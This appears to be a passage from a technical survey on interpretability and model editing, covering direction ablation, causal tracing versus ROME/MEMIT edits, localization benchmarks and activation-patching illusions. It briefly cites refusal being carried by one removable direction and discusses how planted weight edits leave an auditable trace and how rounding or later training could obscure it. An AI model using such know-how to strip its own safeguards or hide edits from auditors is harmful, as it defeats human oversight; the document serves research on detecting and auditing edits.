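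The question of which direction was removed has a single answer, $r$ (or $-r$, which gives the same edit). A related result concerns the direction that originally carried a concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers cannot tell two classes of text apart if and only if the average activations of the two classes are equal. It follows, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*, that if removing one dimension stops every linear classifier from telling the classes apart, that dimension must be the difference between the two averages.

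But this difference depends on the texts and on the layer. Removing a direction computed at layer 10 may not equalize the averages at layer 20, so a classifier trained there might still correctly detect sentiment in the edited model. When grading a tool, it is therefore safest to treat the $r$ that the researcher removed as the known answer, not the concept it stood for.

### The trace in the weights

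The formula implies that the edit leaves a recognizable mark. Since $r^TW' = 0$ for every writing matrix, the sum

$$S = \sum_i W'_i W_i'^T$$

satisfies $Sr = 0$. In other words, $r$ is a direction that no writing matrix in the model can produce. An unedited model should normally have no such direction, because its embedding matrix alone has tens of thousands of columns, one per token, in a space of only a few thousand dimensions. An auditor with only the edited model could compute the eigenvectors of $S$ and pick out the one whose eigenvalue is zero. That would recover $r$ without running the model or knowing which behavior to look for.

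This follows from the algebra, not from an experiment. It also gives the direction but not its meaning. To learn the meaning, the auditor could add $r$ back into the stream and see how the outputs change, since the edit doesn't alter the matrices that read from the stream.

Rounding the edited weights should obscure the trace only slightly. In the example, rounding to one decimal place turns the second column of $W'$ into $(-0.6, 0.5)$, which has a component of 0.04 along $r$, compared with 4.4 before the edit. Developers usually store weights in 16-bit formats, which are much more precise than one decimal place here.

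Later training could do more damage, because gradient descent doesn't keep $r^TW'$ at zero. An update restores some of the component whenever writing along $r$ would lower the loss, so training on a task that needs sentiment should restore it faster than training on an unrelated task. Finetuning only the matrices that read from the stream would leave $r^TW'$ at zero.

Partial ablation leaves a less distinct trace than full ablation. If the researcher subtracts only 90% of $rr^TW$, the example keeps $(0.3, 0.44)$ along $r$. The direction is then weak but not missing, so to recognize the edit the auditor would have to know how weak the weakest directions in ordinary models are.

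Another form of partial ablation edits only some components. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) applied this to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer and do worse when it is very short. They computed a "short reasoning" direction for each layer and removed it from the output weights of about 2% of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 82.3% to 89.0%. The shortest 5% of responses to these problems grew from an average of 73 tokens to 93, so the edit reduced the behavior without eliminating it.

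The formula predicts no missing direction in that model, because the other heads and the MLPs can still write along the removed directions. Inspecting the edited heads one by one wouldn't help much either, because every head, edited or not, has many directions it can't produce. In a model with 32 heads per layer, each head typically writes to at most one thirty-second of the stream's dimensions.

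### One direction or several

One direction accounts for much of a model's behavior on sentiment, but it's less clear that it accounts for all of it. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1.4b by swapping the component along a learned direction between positive and negative reviews. With one direction, learned from template reviews, the swap reversed the model's classification of 53.5% of real reviews. With a two-dimensional subspace it reversed 49.0%, and with three dimensions 39.4%. A larger subspace can always include the best single direction, so the decline more likely means that the extra dimensions were fitted to the templates and carried over badly to real text than that sentiment has only one direction. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could split into more specific ones.

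In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) found structure of this kind. They wrote up 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between representations of good and bad outcomes pointed in almost the same direction for new events as for those used to find it, with median cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But for individual pairs of texts, removing this shared direction left 83–91% of the length of the difference. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. When they added the tone components to Llama's activations, blind judges preferred the steered text for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment. So at least some of the remainder concerns how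 a text expresses sentiment, and one direction may still be enough to control whether the text is positive or negative.

Refusal is the best-known behavior linked to a single direction. Arditi and colleagues report that it depends largely on one direction in each of 13 open chat models.

Other behaviors fit this account less well. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give up a correct trivia answer when the user objects. They looked for a direction that separates these reversals from kept answers, and scored it by how often it ranks a reversal above a kept answer (50% is chance).

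| Model | Ranking score | Change in reversals after ablation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

All three directions beat shuffled labels, but only one ablation had a clear effect, and it removed only about a quarter of the reversals. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's ranking score predicts whether removing it matters, but three models are too few to establish this. Anyone who planted this edit in Llama-3.1-8B would know exactly how the weights had changed but would have no change in behavior for a tool to explain. The effect in Qwen2.5-7B is also small enough for numerical precision to matter. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed about one in ten verdicts on individual exchanges, so Aamir and Bin Adil ran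 everything in 32-bit.

### When zero is the wrong value

Ablation sets the component along $r$ to zero, which makes sense if zero means that the behavior is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because typical activations are often far from the origin. Suppose the component along a sentiment direction averages 9 on positive reviews and 5 on negative ones. Neutral text might then be near 7, and ablation would move every text to 0, a value that later layers may never have received in training. The affine alternative picks a reference state $v_0$ and moves every text to its level instead:

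$$h' = h - rr^Th + rr^Tv_0$$

The difference matters in some models. Plain ablation made a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, produce nonsense, and restoring the reference level made its text coherent again. An editor could add this correction to the weights as a constant bias, but the matrices' outputs would still have no component along $r$, so the trace would remain.

Plain ablation can also disturb more than it has to. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, show that it is the least disturbing way to erase a concept from linear classifiers if activations average zero, are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Real activations generally don't meet these conditions. The general solution comes from LEACE. For two classes whose averages differ by $\delta$, with overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

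$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The inverse covariance plays much the same role here as $C^{-1}$ does in ROME's update. It would also change the trace the edit leaves. If someone applied this formula to every writing matrix with one fixed $\Sigma$, the direction that no matrix could produce would be $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so an auditor who took it for $\delta$ would have the wrong vector. A smaller average disturbance doesn't guarantee better behavior. In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE didn't improve control over the model and in many cases made it worse.

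## Does causal tracing predict where an edit will work?

Direction ablation changes every layer, but anyone who uses ROME has to pick one. Meng and colleagues picked a middle layer of GPT-2 XL because the MLPs there had the largest causal tracing effects, averaged over 1,000 facts.

Meng and colleagues then tested this choice by running ROME at different combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to paraphrases at layer 18, within the range of layers that causal tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store facts.

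However, they were comparing two averages, which can agree even if tracing doesn't predict the best layer to edit for any individual fact. Suppose tracing places half of a model's facts at layer 4 and the other half at layer 8, and edits at layer 6 work best for all of them. If the tracing windows are wide enough to blur the two peaks together, the average tracing effect will also peak at layer 6. To rule this out, researchers have to compare tracing and editing results for each fact.

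### Testing the link fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this with GPT-J. From about a tenth of CounterFact, they kept the 652 facts that the model already completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. They used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. (Their layer 6 is ROME's default layer 5, because they number the layers from 1 and Meng and colleagues number them from 0.) For each fact and layer, they recorded the rewrite score and the fractional tracing effect, taking the largest effect at any token with their default window of five layers.

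Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The tracing effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 for some of these facts and at layers 16 to 20 for others. The exact positions depend partly on the window size, because a window centered near the first or last layer extends past the end of the model and restores fewer states.

At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's tracing effect and how easily the fact could be edited there was −0.13. It would be positive if tracing predicted where edits work, but facts with stronger effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

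Hase and colleagues also fitted three linear regressions to the rewrite scores from all layers together. The $R^2$ of a regression is the share of the variance in the scores that it accounts for. It is 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average score, and 1 if they are perfect.

- **Layer only.** The prediction for each edit is the average score at its layer. $R^2$ is 0.947.
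- **Tracing effect only.** A single straight line relates the score to the tracing effect, whatever the layer. $R^2$ is 0.016.
- **Both.** Each layer has its own straight line. $R^2$ is 0.948.

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect accounts for only another 0.1% of the variance in rewrite score. Predictions based on the layer were off by 0.02 on average, and those based on the tracing effect were off by 0.21.

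### How much of this is a ceiling effect?

Nearly all of the 94.7% figure seems to come from one layer, so it is weaker evidence that the choice of layer matters than it first appears. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. The published errors imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. With the other eight layers averaging above 96%, the spread can be that large only if edits at layer 28 almost always failed.

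Edits at layer 28 should fail, because no attention comes after the last MLP to carry the new value to the end of the prompt. A regression that only distinguished layer 28 from the other eight layers would therefore do almost as well as one that distinguished all nine. The gap between 0.947 and 0.016 helps little in choosing among those eight.

The correlations within single layers are more informative, but they are also limited by a ceiling effect. At layer 6 the average rewrite score was 99%. Hase and colleagues had tuned the editing methods to keep the score from going higher, but this still left little variation for tracing to predict, and some of that variation may be noise. A correlation near zero could mean that tracing identifies the wrong layers, or that edits work so well at every layer that no choice of layer is wrong.

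They repeated the regressions with other measures of success, which have more room to vary. These are the $R^2$ values for ROME:

| Score | Layer only | Tracing effect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighborhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Overall (average of the three) | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 |

The ceiling is much less of a concern for the paraphrase scores. Layer choice leaves 72% of their variance unexplained, so there was plenty left for tracing to predict, but it accounted for only 2.4 percentage points. Some of that 72% may be unpredictable. For example, CounterFact puts unrelated text before its paraphrases, which could affect the scores regardless of where the edit was made.

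The other two scores are less informative. Neither layer nor tracing predicts neighborhood scores, and it isn't obvious why the location of one fact should predict the damage to another. The overall score includes the rewrite score, so the failures at layer 28 affect it too. At most layers, though, facts with stronger tracing effects had slightly lower overall scores, a direction that $R^2$ can't show.

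The regressions also don't hold the fact constant, so they don't show which layer is best for editing a particular fact. None of these scores fixes that. Suppose GPT-J assigns such a high probability to the Space Needle being in Seattle that tracing effects are strong at many layers and edits are hard at all of them. Facts like this would push the correlation at each layer downward, even if tracing correctly ranked the layers for every fact. A regression with a separate baseline for each fact would remove this problem.

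Hase and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The results were much the same on GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE dataset, with a tracing window of ten layers, and with tracing effects taken only at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its edit. With the original unscaled measures, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006. A different localization method, which sets clean states to zero and measures how much of the answer's probability disappears, didn't predict edit success either.

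One check addressed the possibility that every layer stores part of each fact. It used only 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, layer choice alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.929.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing measures what restores a true answer, whereas a ROME edit installs a false one. This difference might have hidden a real connection, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems. In their example, the prompt says that the Autonomous University of Madrid is located in, and the model completes it with "Spain". The standard problem, which they call error injection, is to make it answer "Sweden". The others are:

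- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer that it gave when noise hid the subject.
- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less probable.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" even more probable.
- **Fact forcing:** add noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and make the model answer "Spain" anyway.

They tried each problem with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, constrained finetuning of one layer, and constrained finetuning of five adjacent layers. Constrained finetuning limits how far any weight can move. The five-layer methods can change exactly the layers that a tracing window restores. The table shows how much more of the variance in rewrite scores, in percentage points, the tracing effect explained beyond layer choice alone.

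| Editing problem | Finetuning, 1 layer | Finetuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Matching the five edited layers to the tracing window made little difference to erasure. This is perhaps the most surprising result, since knowing where a fact is stored should make it easier to remove.

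The link between causal tracing and edit success is clearest in fact forcing, but only with finetuning. The maximum gain of 3.2 percentage points in explained variance slightly understates this link, because layer choice had already explained 63% of the variance and tracing accounted for about 9% of the rest. On its own, tracing had an $R^2$ of 0.10, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. The relationship is real but weak, and Hase and colleagues found that it was still better to ignore the trace and always edit an early or middle layer.

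"Does Localization Inform Editing?" attributes the link between tracing results and edit success in fact forcing to the noisy input. Fact amplification also raises the probability of the same target, so fact forcing differs mainly in the noise. But with ROME, the link was only 0.3 points on the same noisy input, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Fact forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to name the right country when it can't tell which university the prompt is about.

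### Why edits work away from the traced layers

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing address different problems. Tracing identifies which internal states carry information about a fact as the model runs, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. If they are right, the traces may be accurate, but a successful edit doesn't confirm them.

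They suggest that an edit can succeed where a fact doesn't seem to be stored because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A large enough addition at one layer might override what five or ten others contribute. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example that fits this explanation in *KnowledgeDebugger*. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. Tracing pointed to layer 7, but an edit at the default layer 17 succeeded, and editing layer 7 gave qualitatively similar results. When they converted the residual stream into token predictions layer by layer, "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24. In the unedited model, "South" (for South Africa) didn't reach the top until layer 42. This difference is consistent with the edit overpowering the old fact instead of replacing it.

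Hase and colleagues hypothesize that a fact could enter the stream at almost any layer. They acknowledge that, if so, it's odd that rearranging a transformer's layers does so much damage, citing work on BERT by Zhao and colleagues. Meng and colleagues cited Zhao and colleagues for nearly the opposite claim, that layers can be swapped with little effect, when they conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. Both claims could be right if swapping neighboring layers is mostly harmless but swapping distant ones isn't. The hypothesis would then hold for a range of layers but not for the whole model.

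Optimization may also explain why location matters so little. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used a classifier to pick the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. When they added a simple precomputed vector to the heads' outputs, the chosen heads did far better than random ones. When they optimized the edit instead, this advantage mostly disappeared. They then optimized edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as finetuning the whole model, even though the classifier had done poorly on all five heads.

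ROME optimizes its new value too, so its high scores at nearly every layer seem to show that a strong enough editing method works at many locations, rather than that the measurements are flawed. A cruder edit might be more sensitive to location, but not necessarily a fairer test. Wang and Veitch suspect that their simple edit favored the chosen heads because the edit and the choice of heads were based on the same activation statistics.

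Causal tracing may also be wrong about where facts are stored. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how they worded the prompt. For the Space Needle, rewording moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but a stored fact shouldn't move when the question changes. Hase and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish inaccurate traces from accurate ones that don't matter for editing, because nobody knows independently where GPT-J stores the 652 facts they tested. To distinguish them, researchers need facts whose location they chose.

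Causal tracing still has some use for editing. It led Meng and colleagues to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues credit it for this, although they note that this evidence, too, is a comparison of averages.

They also limit their conclusions to short English prompts about simple relations, the localization and editing methods they tried, and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. Larger models could behave differently.

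### Newer models

Researchers still use averaged traces to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) describes tracing six models and editing the seven adjacent layers with the largest combined effect (layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B). In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used traces to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but they also tested eight candidate bands on 1,000 CounterFact records.

Nobody seems to have repeated the fact-by-fact regressions on a model from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence is mostly about averages across facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, as it does in ordinary models. MEMIT worked across a broad range of layers, and the best layers for editing overlapped with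 the traced layers but didn't match them exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose their layers by measuring edit success directly.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a trained network to compute the weight changes. On Gemma3, its success rate was 95.2% at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers. Both rates are close to 100%, but tracing had a larger advantage on a finer-grained test of generalization, 75.0% against 70.9%. The good results at the last layers also suggest that ROME fails at layer 28 of GPT-J because it edits at the subject's token, rather than because the layer is late.

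Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, give a different reason to distrust localization. They tracked the components responsible for various tasks while finetuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and found that these components changed during training, so locating them beforehand gave outdated results. The MLP components changed much less than the attention components, which may be why locating components before editing seems to work for factual edits.

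The closest thing to a follow-up is *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026). They used R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. This holds the fact constant, which Hase and colleagues' regressions didn't do, and shows how much a perfect method of choosing layers could gain.

Even if causal tracing identified the best layer for every fact, it could hardly improve rewrite accuracy on CounterFact. Editing each fact at its own best layer gave 100% rewrite accuracy on all three models, but editing every fact at one well-chosen layer already gave 98.7% on GPT-2 XL, 99.95% on LLaMA2-7B and 100% on Gemma3-12B. Different layers could also work almost equally well. On Gemma3-12B, layer 35 reached 100% and layer 8 reached 99.4%.

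WikiBio, a dataset with longer prompts, leaves more room:

| Layer used for WikiBio edits | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best single layer for all facts | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Single layer chosen by averaged tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

The first row is somewhat inflated, because picking the best of dozens of results after the fact also rewards luck. Even so, the layer that tracing chose performed well below the best single layer. Datta and colleagues report that tracing still beats choosing layers at random, so the averages carry some information. They didn't trace each WikiBio fact separately to see whether its peak matched its own best layer. That would be a better test than one on CounterFact, because the choice of layer makes a difference on WikiBio.

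## Tests in which the right location is known

A researcher can create a test case with a known location by teaching a model something new and choosing beforehand which weights the training may change. Chang and colleagues built a benchmark called INJ (for injection) this way. A companion benchmark, DEL (for deletion), uses text that a model has already memorized.

INJ uses 156 sentences that define things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The four models, two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, were trained on older text. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the columns of its MLP output matrices, across all layers. They trained only those columns, using the ordinary next-token loss, until the model had memorized the whole sentence.

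Each column belongs to one neuron, so finding the trained columns means identifying the right neurons. A localization method returns a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer and is scored by its recall, the share of the trained neurons that it returns. Random guessing gives an average recall equal to the percentage returned.

### Five methods

The methods differ greatly in cost. The times below are for one memorized passage in Pythia-6.9b on a single graphics processor.

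- Activations (0.3 seconds) multiplies each neuron's average activity during the passage by the length of its column.
- Slimming (12 seconds) learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every neuron. It penalizes the sum of the multipliers, so the model has to reproduce the passage with as few neurons as possible.
- Hard Concrete (1 minute) works like Slimming but pushes each multiplier close to either 0 or 1.
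- Integrated gradients (43 minutes) scales a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the right tokens' probabilities respond to each neuron along the way.
- Zero-Out (8.5 hours) switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the passage.

Slimming and Hard Concrete come from research on pruning, which shrinks networks by removing unneeded parts. The table shows each method's recall when Chang and colleagues had trained 0.1% of the columns and the method returned 0.5% of the neurons.

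| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8b | Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 93.7% | 68.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 94.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| Zero-Out | 90.9% | 31.9% | 26.6% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 84.8% | 29.7% | 30.2% | 39.6% |
| Activations | 51.5% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance. But when a method returns five times as many neurons as were trained, at least four in five of the neurons it returns must be wrong. When Hard Concrete returned only 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9b, about as many as were trained, its recall was 46.4%, so slightly more than half of the neurons it returned were wrong.

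Recall was lower when the injection was larger. On GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete found 47.5% of the trained neurons when both the injection and the method's selection covered 0.1% of the model, and 29.7% when both covered 1%. Chang and colleagues suggest that a smaller injection concentrates the information more. They also acknowledge that some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing to the memory. If so, a method that correctly leaves them out has lower recall.

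### Deleting text that a model already knows

For DEL, Chang and colleagues collected passages that the pretrained models could already reproduce almost word for word, 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. They included poems, software licenses and the signs of the zodiac in order. Since nobody knows which neurons hold these passages, the test switches off the neurons a method picked and counts how many tokens the model still predicts correctly. If the method picked well, the model should lose the target passage and keep the other memorized passages.

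The next table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons in each layer except the lowest. The first number is for the target passage and the second for the others.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8b | Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not run |
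| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The pruning methods erased the most, but they also did more damage to other passages than integrated gradients did. In GPT-2 XL, the damage often fell on related text. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address damaged other addresses, and similar damage occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for several related passages. DEL can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't have a known set of correct neurons for each passage.

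Chang and colleagues also tried deleting the same number of neurons from a single layer of GPT-2 XL instead of spreading the deletions over 47 layers. This erased much less of the target passage, except in the first layer, where the deletions badly damaged every passage. Passages learned in ordinary training therefore seem to depend on many layers at once.

### Where the two benchmarks agree

Chang and colleagues report that INJ and DEL rank the five methods in the same order. Their scores support this at the top of the ranking, where the two pruning methods lead on both benchmarks. They ran significance tests only on the pruning methods' lead over integrated gradients, and nearly all of the results were significant.

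The rest of the ranking is less consistent. On Pythia-6.9b, Activations found 59.5% of the injected neurons and integrated gradients found 39.6%, but integrated gradients erased more of the target in DEL. The same reversal occurs on Pythia-2.8b. One possible reason is that the Activations score includes the length of each neuron's column. If training made the injected columns longer, the method could find them partly by their length. That clue wouldn't exist for a passage learned in ordinary training. This is a guess, but it would explain why Activations improved so much when fewer columns had to hold the whole sentence.

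The pruning methods may also lead in DEL partly because their objective resembles what DEL measures. They look for a small set of neurons that lets the model keep predicting the passage, and DEL measures how well the model predicts the passage without those neurons. INJ avoids this problem by comparing a method's answer with a list of neurons drawn at random before training.

### How an injection differs from a ROME edit

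INJ and ROME both change MLP output matrices, but in different patterns. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, so a 0.1% injection changes about 307 columns, or roughly six per layer. Training can move each of these columns in its own direction. ROME normally changes all 6,400 columns of one matrix, each by some multiple of the same vector.

INJ's scoring would therefore make no sense for a ROME edit. A method that returns 0.5% of the neurons in every layer could find at most 0.5% of the neurons whose columns ROME changed. A fairer test would check whether the edited layer stands out from the others.

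INJ also draws new columns for every sentence, so no fixed answer can beat chance. Researchers who test tools on ROME edits could get the same protection by editing a random layer instead of the default one, since ROME works at nearly every layer.

The planted content differs too. INJ adds the exact wording of a sentence about something the model has never encountered, so there is no old answer to compete with. A typical ROME edit overrides an existing answer and should also work for paraphrases. INJ's training does nothing to protect the model's other abilities, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, whereas ROME uses the matrix $C$ to limit the disturbance to other keys.

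### Does a successful edit show that the location was right?

When the right location is unknown, researchers often edit the place that a localization method picked. If the model's behavior changes as expected, they count this as evidence that the method was right. The strength of this evidence depends on a comparison with edits at other places, and a fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each place.

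Wang and Veitch compared sets of attention heads in their study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They trained a separate edit for each set because a precomputed vector may suit some heads better than others.

Their training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each question $x$, they paired a true answer $y^+$ with a false one $y^-$ and minimized

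$$\sum \left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi$ gives the edited model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ the original model's. The loss is lowest when the edit has shifted the model toward the true answer by a fixed margin, which the researcher sets through $\tau$. Overshooting the margin also raises the loss, which discourages changes larger than necessary.

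To confine the edit to particular heads, they gave it the following form in each layer:

$$r' = r + (a^To)\sum_h W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after the layer's unedited attention, $o$ holds the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream. Training finds $a$ and the vectors $b_h$, but $b_h$ is fixed at zero for every head outside the chosen set. The result is a rank-one update to the layer's attention output matrix. It has the same form as a ROME update, but here gradient descent finds both the column and the row.

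To set an upper limit, they trained an edit that could use every head. They scored each model's answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, since a model could avoid all falsehoods by saying nothing useful. An edit trained at the 16 heads a classifier had selected came close to the upper limit, but edits trained at random heads often did just as well, so the result is not strong evidence for the classifier's choice.

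Their success with edits to single random heads is a little less extreme than it sounds, because the restriction applies to $b_h$ but not to $a$. An edit that writes through one head can still read the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer.

The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. The heads may have some connection to what the model represents as true without being a better place to change its behavior.

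How much this matters depends on what "localized" means. In the weakest sense, a behavior is localized wherever an edit can change it, so any successful edit establishes localization. In the strongest sense, the location must be unique or at least necessary, and monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require this. Wang and Veitch see no useful sense in which a behavior is localized to one place if editing a random place works equally well. That seems right for the claim that 16 particular heads hold truthfulness. But one would also expect their result if truthfulness were spread over many heads, and it comes from one behavior in one model.

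### Edits that use a normally inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for an intervention to succeed in a component that the model doesn't use for the task. They studied a form of activation patching in which a researcher runs a model on prompt B but copies part of an internal state from prompt A. If the part is a single direction, given by a unit vector $v$, the patched state is

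$$h_B' = h_B + (v^Th_A - v^Th_B)\,v$$

Even if the model now gives prompt A's answer, $v$ may not carry the relevant information. It can instead be a mixture of two directions that don't carry that information to the output. One differs between the prompts but has no effect on later parts of the model. The other can change the output but normally has the same value for every prompt.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output weights are $W = (0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$. The input reaches the output only through the third entry, because the first has an output weight of zero and the second is always zero.

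Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$.

1. The two hidden states are $(5,0,5)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Their components along $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $4/\sqrt{2}$.
2. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives $(2,2,0)$, so the patched state is $(3,2,1)$.
3. The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$.

The network behaves as if its input had been 5, even though the third entry is still 1. The patch used a difference in the first entry to switch on the second. Patching either of these entries alone leaves the output at 1.

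A permanent edit can work in the same way. If $v$ can have any length, replacing $h$ with $h - (v^Th)v$ has exactly the same effect on the output as a rank-one edit to the weights:

$$W\big(h - (v^Th)\,v\big) = \big(W - (Wv)\,v^T\big)h$$

In the tiny network, take $v = (2,-1,0)$. Then $Wv = -2$, and the edited weights are $(0,2,1) + 2\,(2,-1,0) = (4,0,1)$. For the hidden state $(1,0,1)$, the output is now $4 + 1 = 5$. The edit succeeded without changing the third weight, the only one the network had been using. The change in the answer comes entirely from the first weight, which was zero before the edit.

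In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Activations along these dimensions can still differ between subjects, and an edit to the matrix can make those differences affect its output.

To test whether ROME edits work like this, Makelov and colleagues took a set of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and looked for the intervention of the form $h - (v^Th)v$ that best matched each one. In layers 20 to 35, the match was close. They then removed from $v$ the part that the original output matrix maps to zero, and every rewrite score fell below 0.001. So in these layers, close imitations of ROME edits depend on information about the subject that reaches the MLP but that its original output matrix discards. Such information can be present whether or not the layer stores the fact, which would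 help explain why ROME works at so many layers. The evidence is less direct for layer 18, which Meng and colleagues chose for this model, because it lies just below the range where the match was close.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a task about names. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to this prediction, but Makelov and colleagues used an optimization method to find a direction in that MLP with a large effect. Patching the direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the entire MLP slightly increased the preference. They also found such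 a direction, with a stronger effect, after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction's existence therefore seems to depend more on where the MLP sits in the model than on what the MLP has learned.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7% on average, enough to reverse it, and the reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can't read. For this reason, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream.

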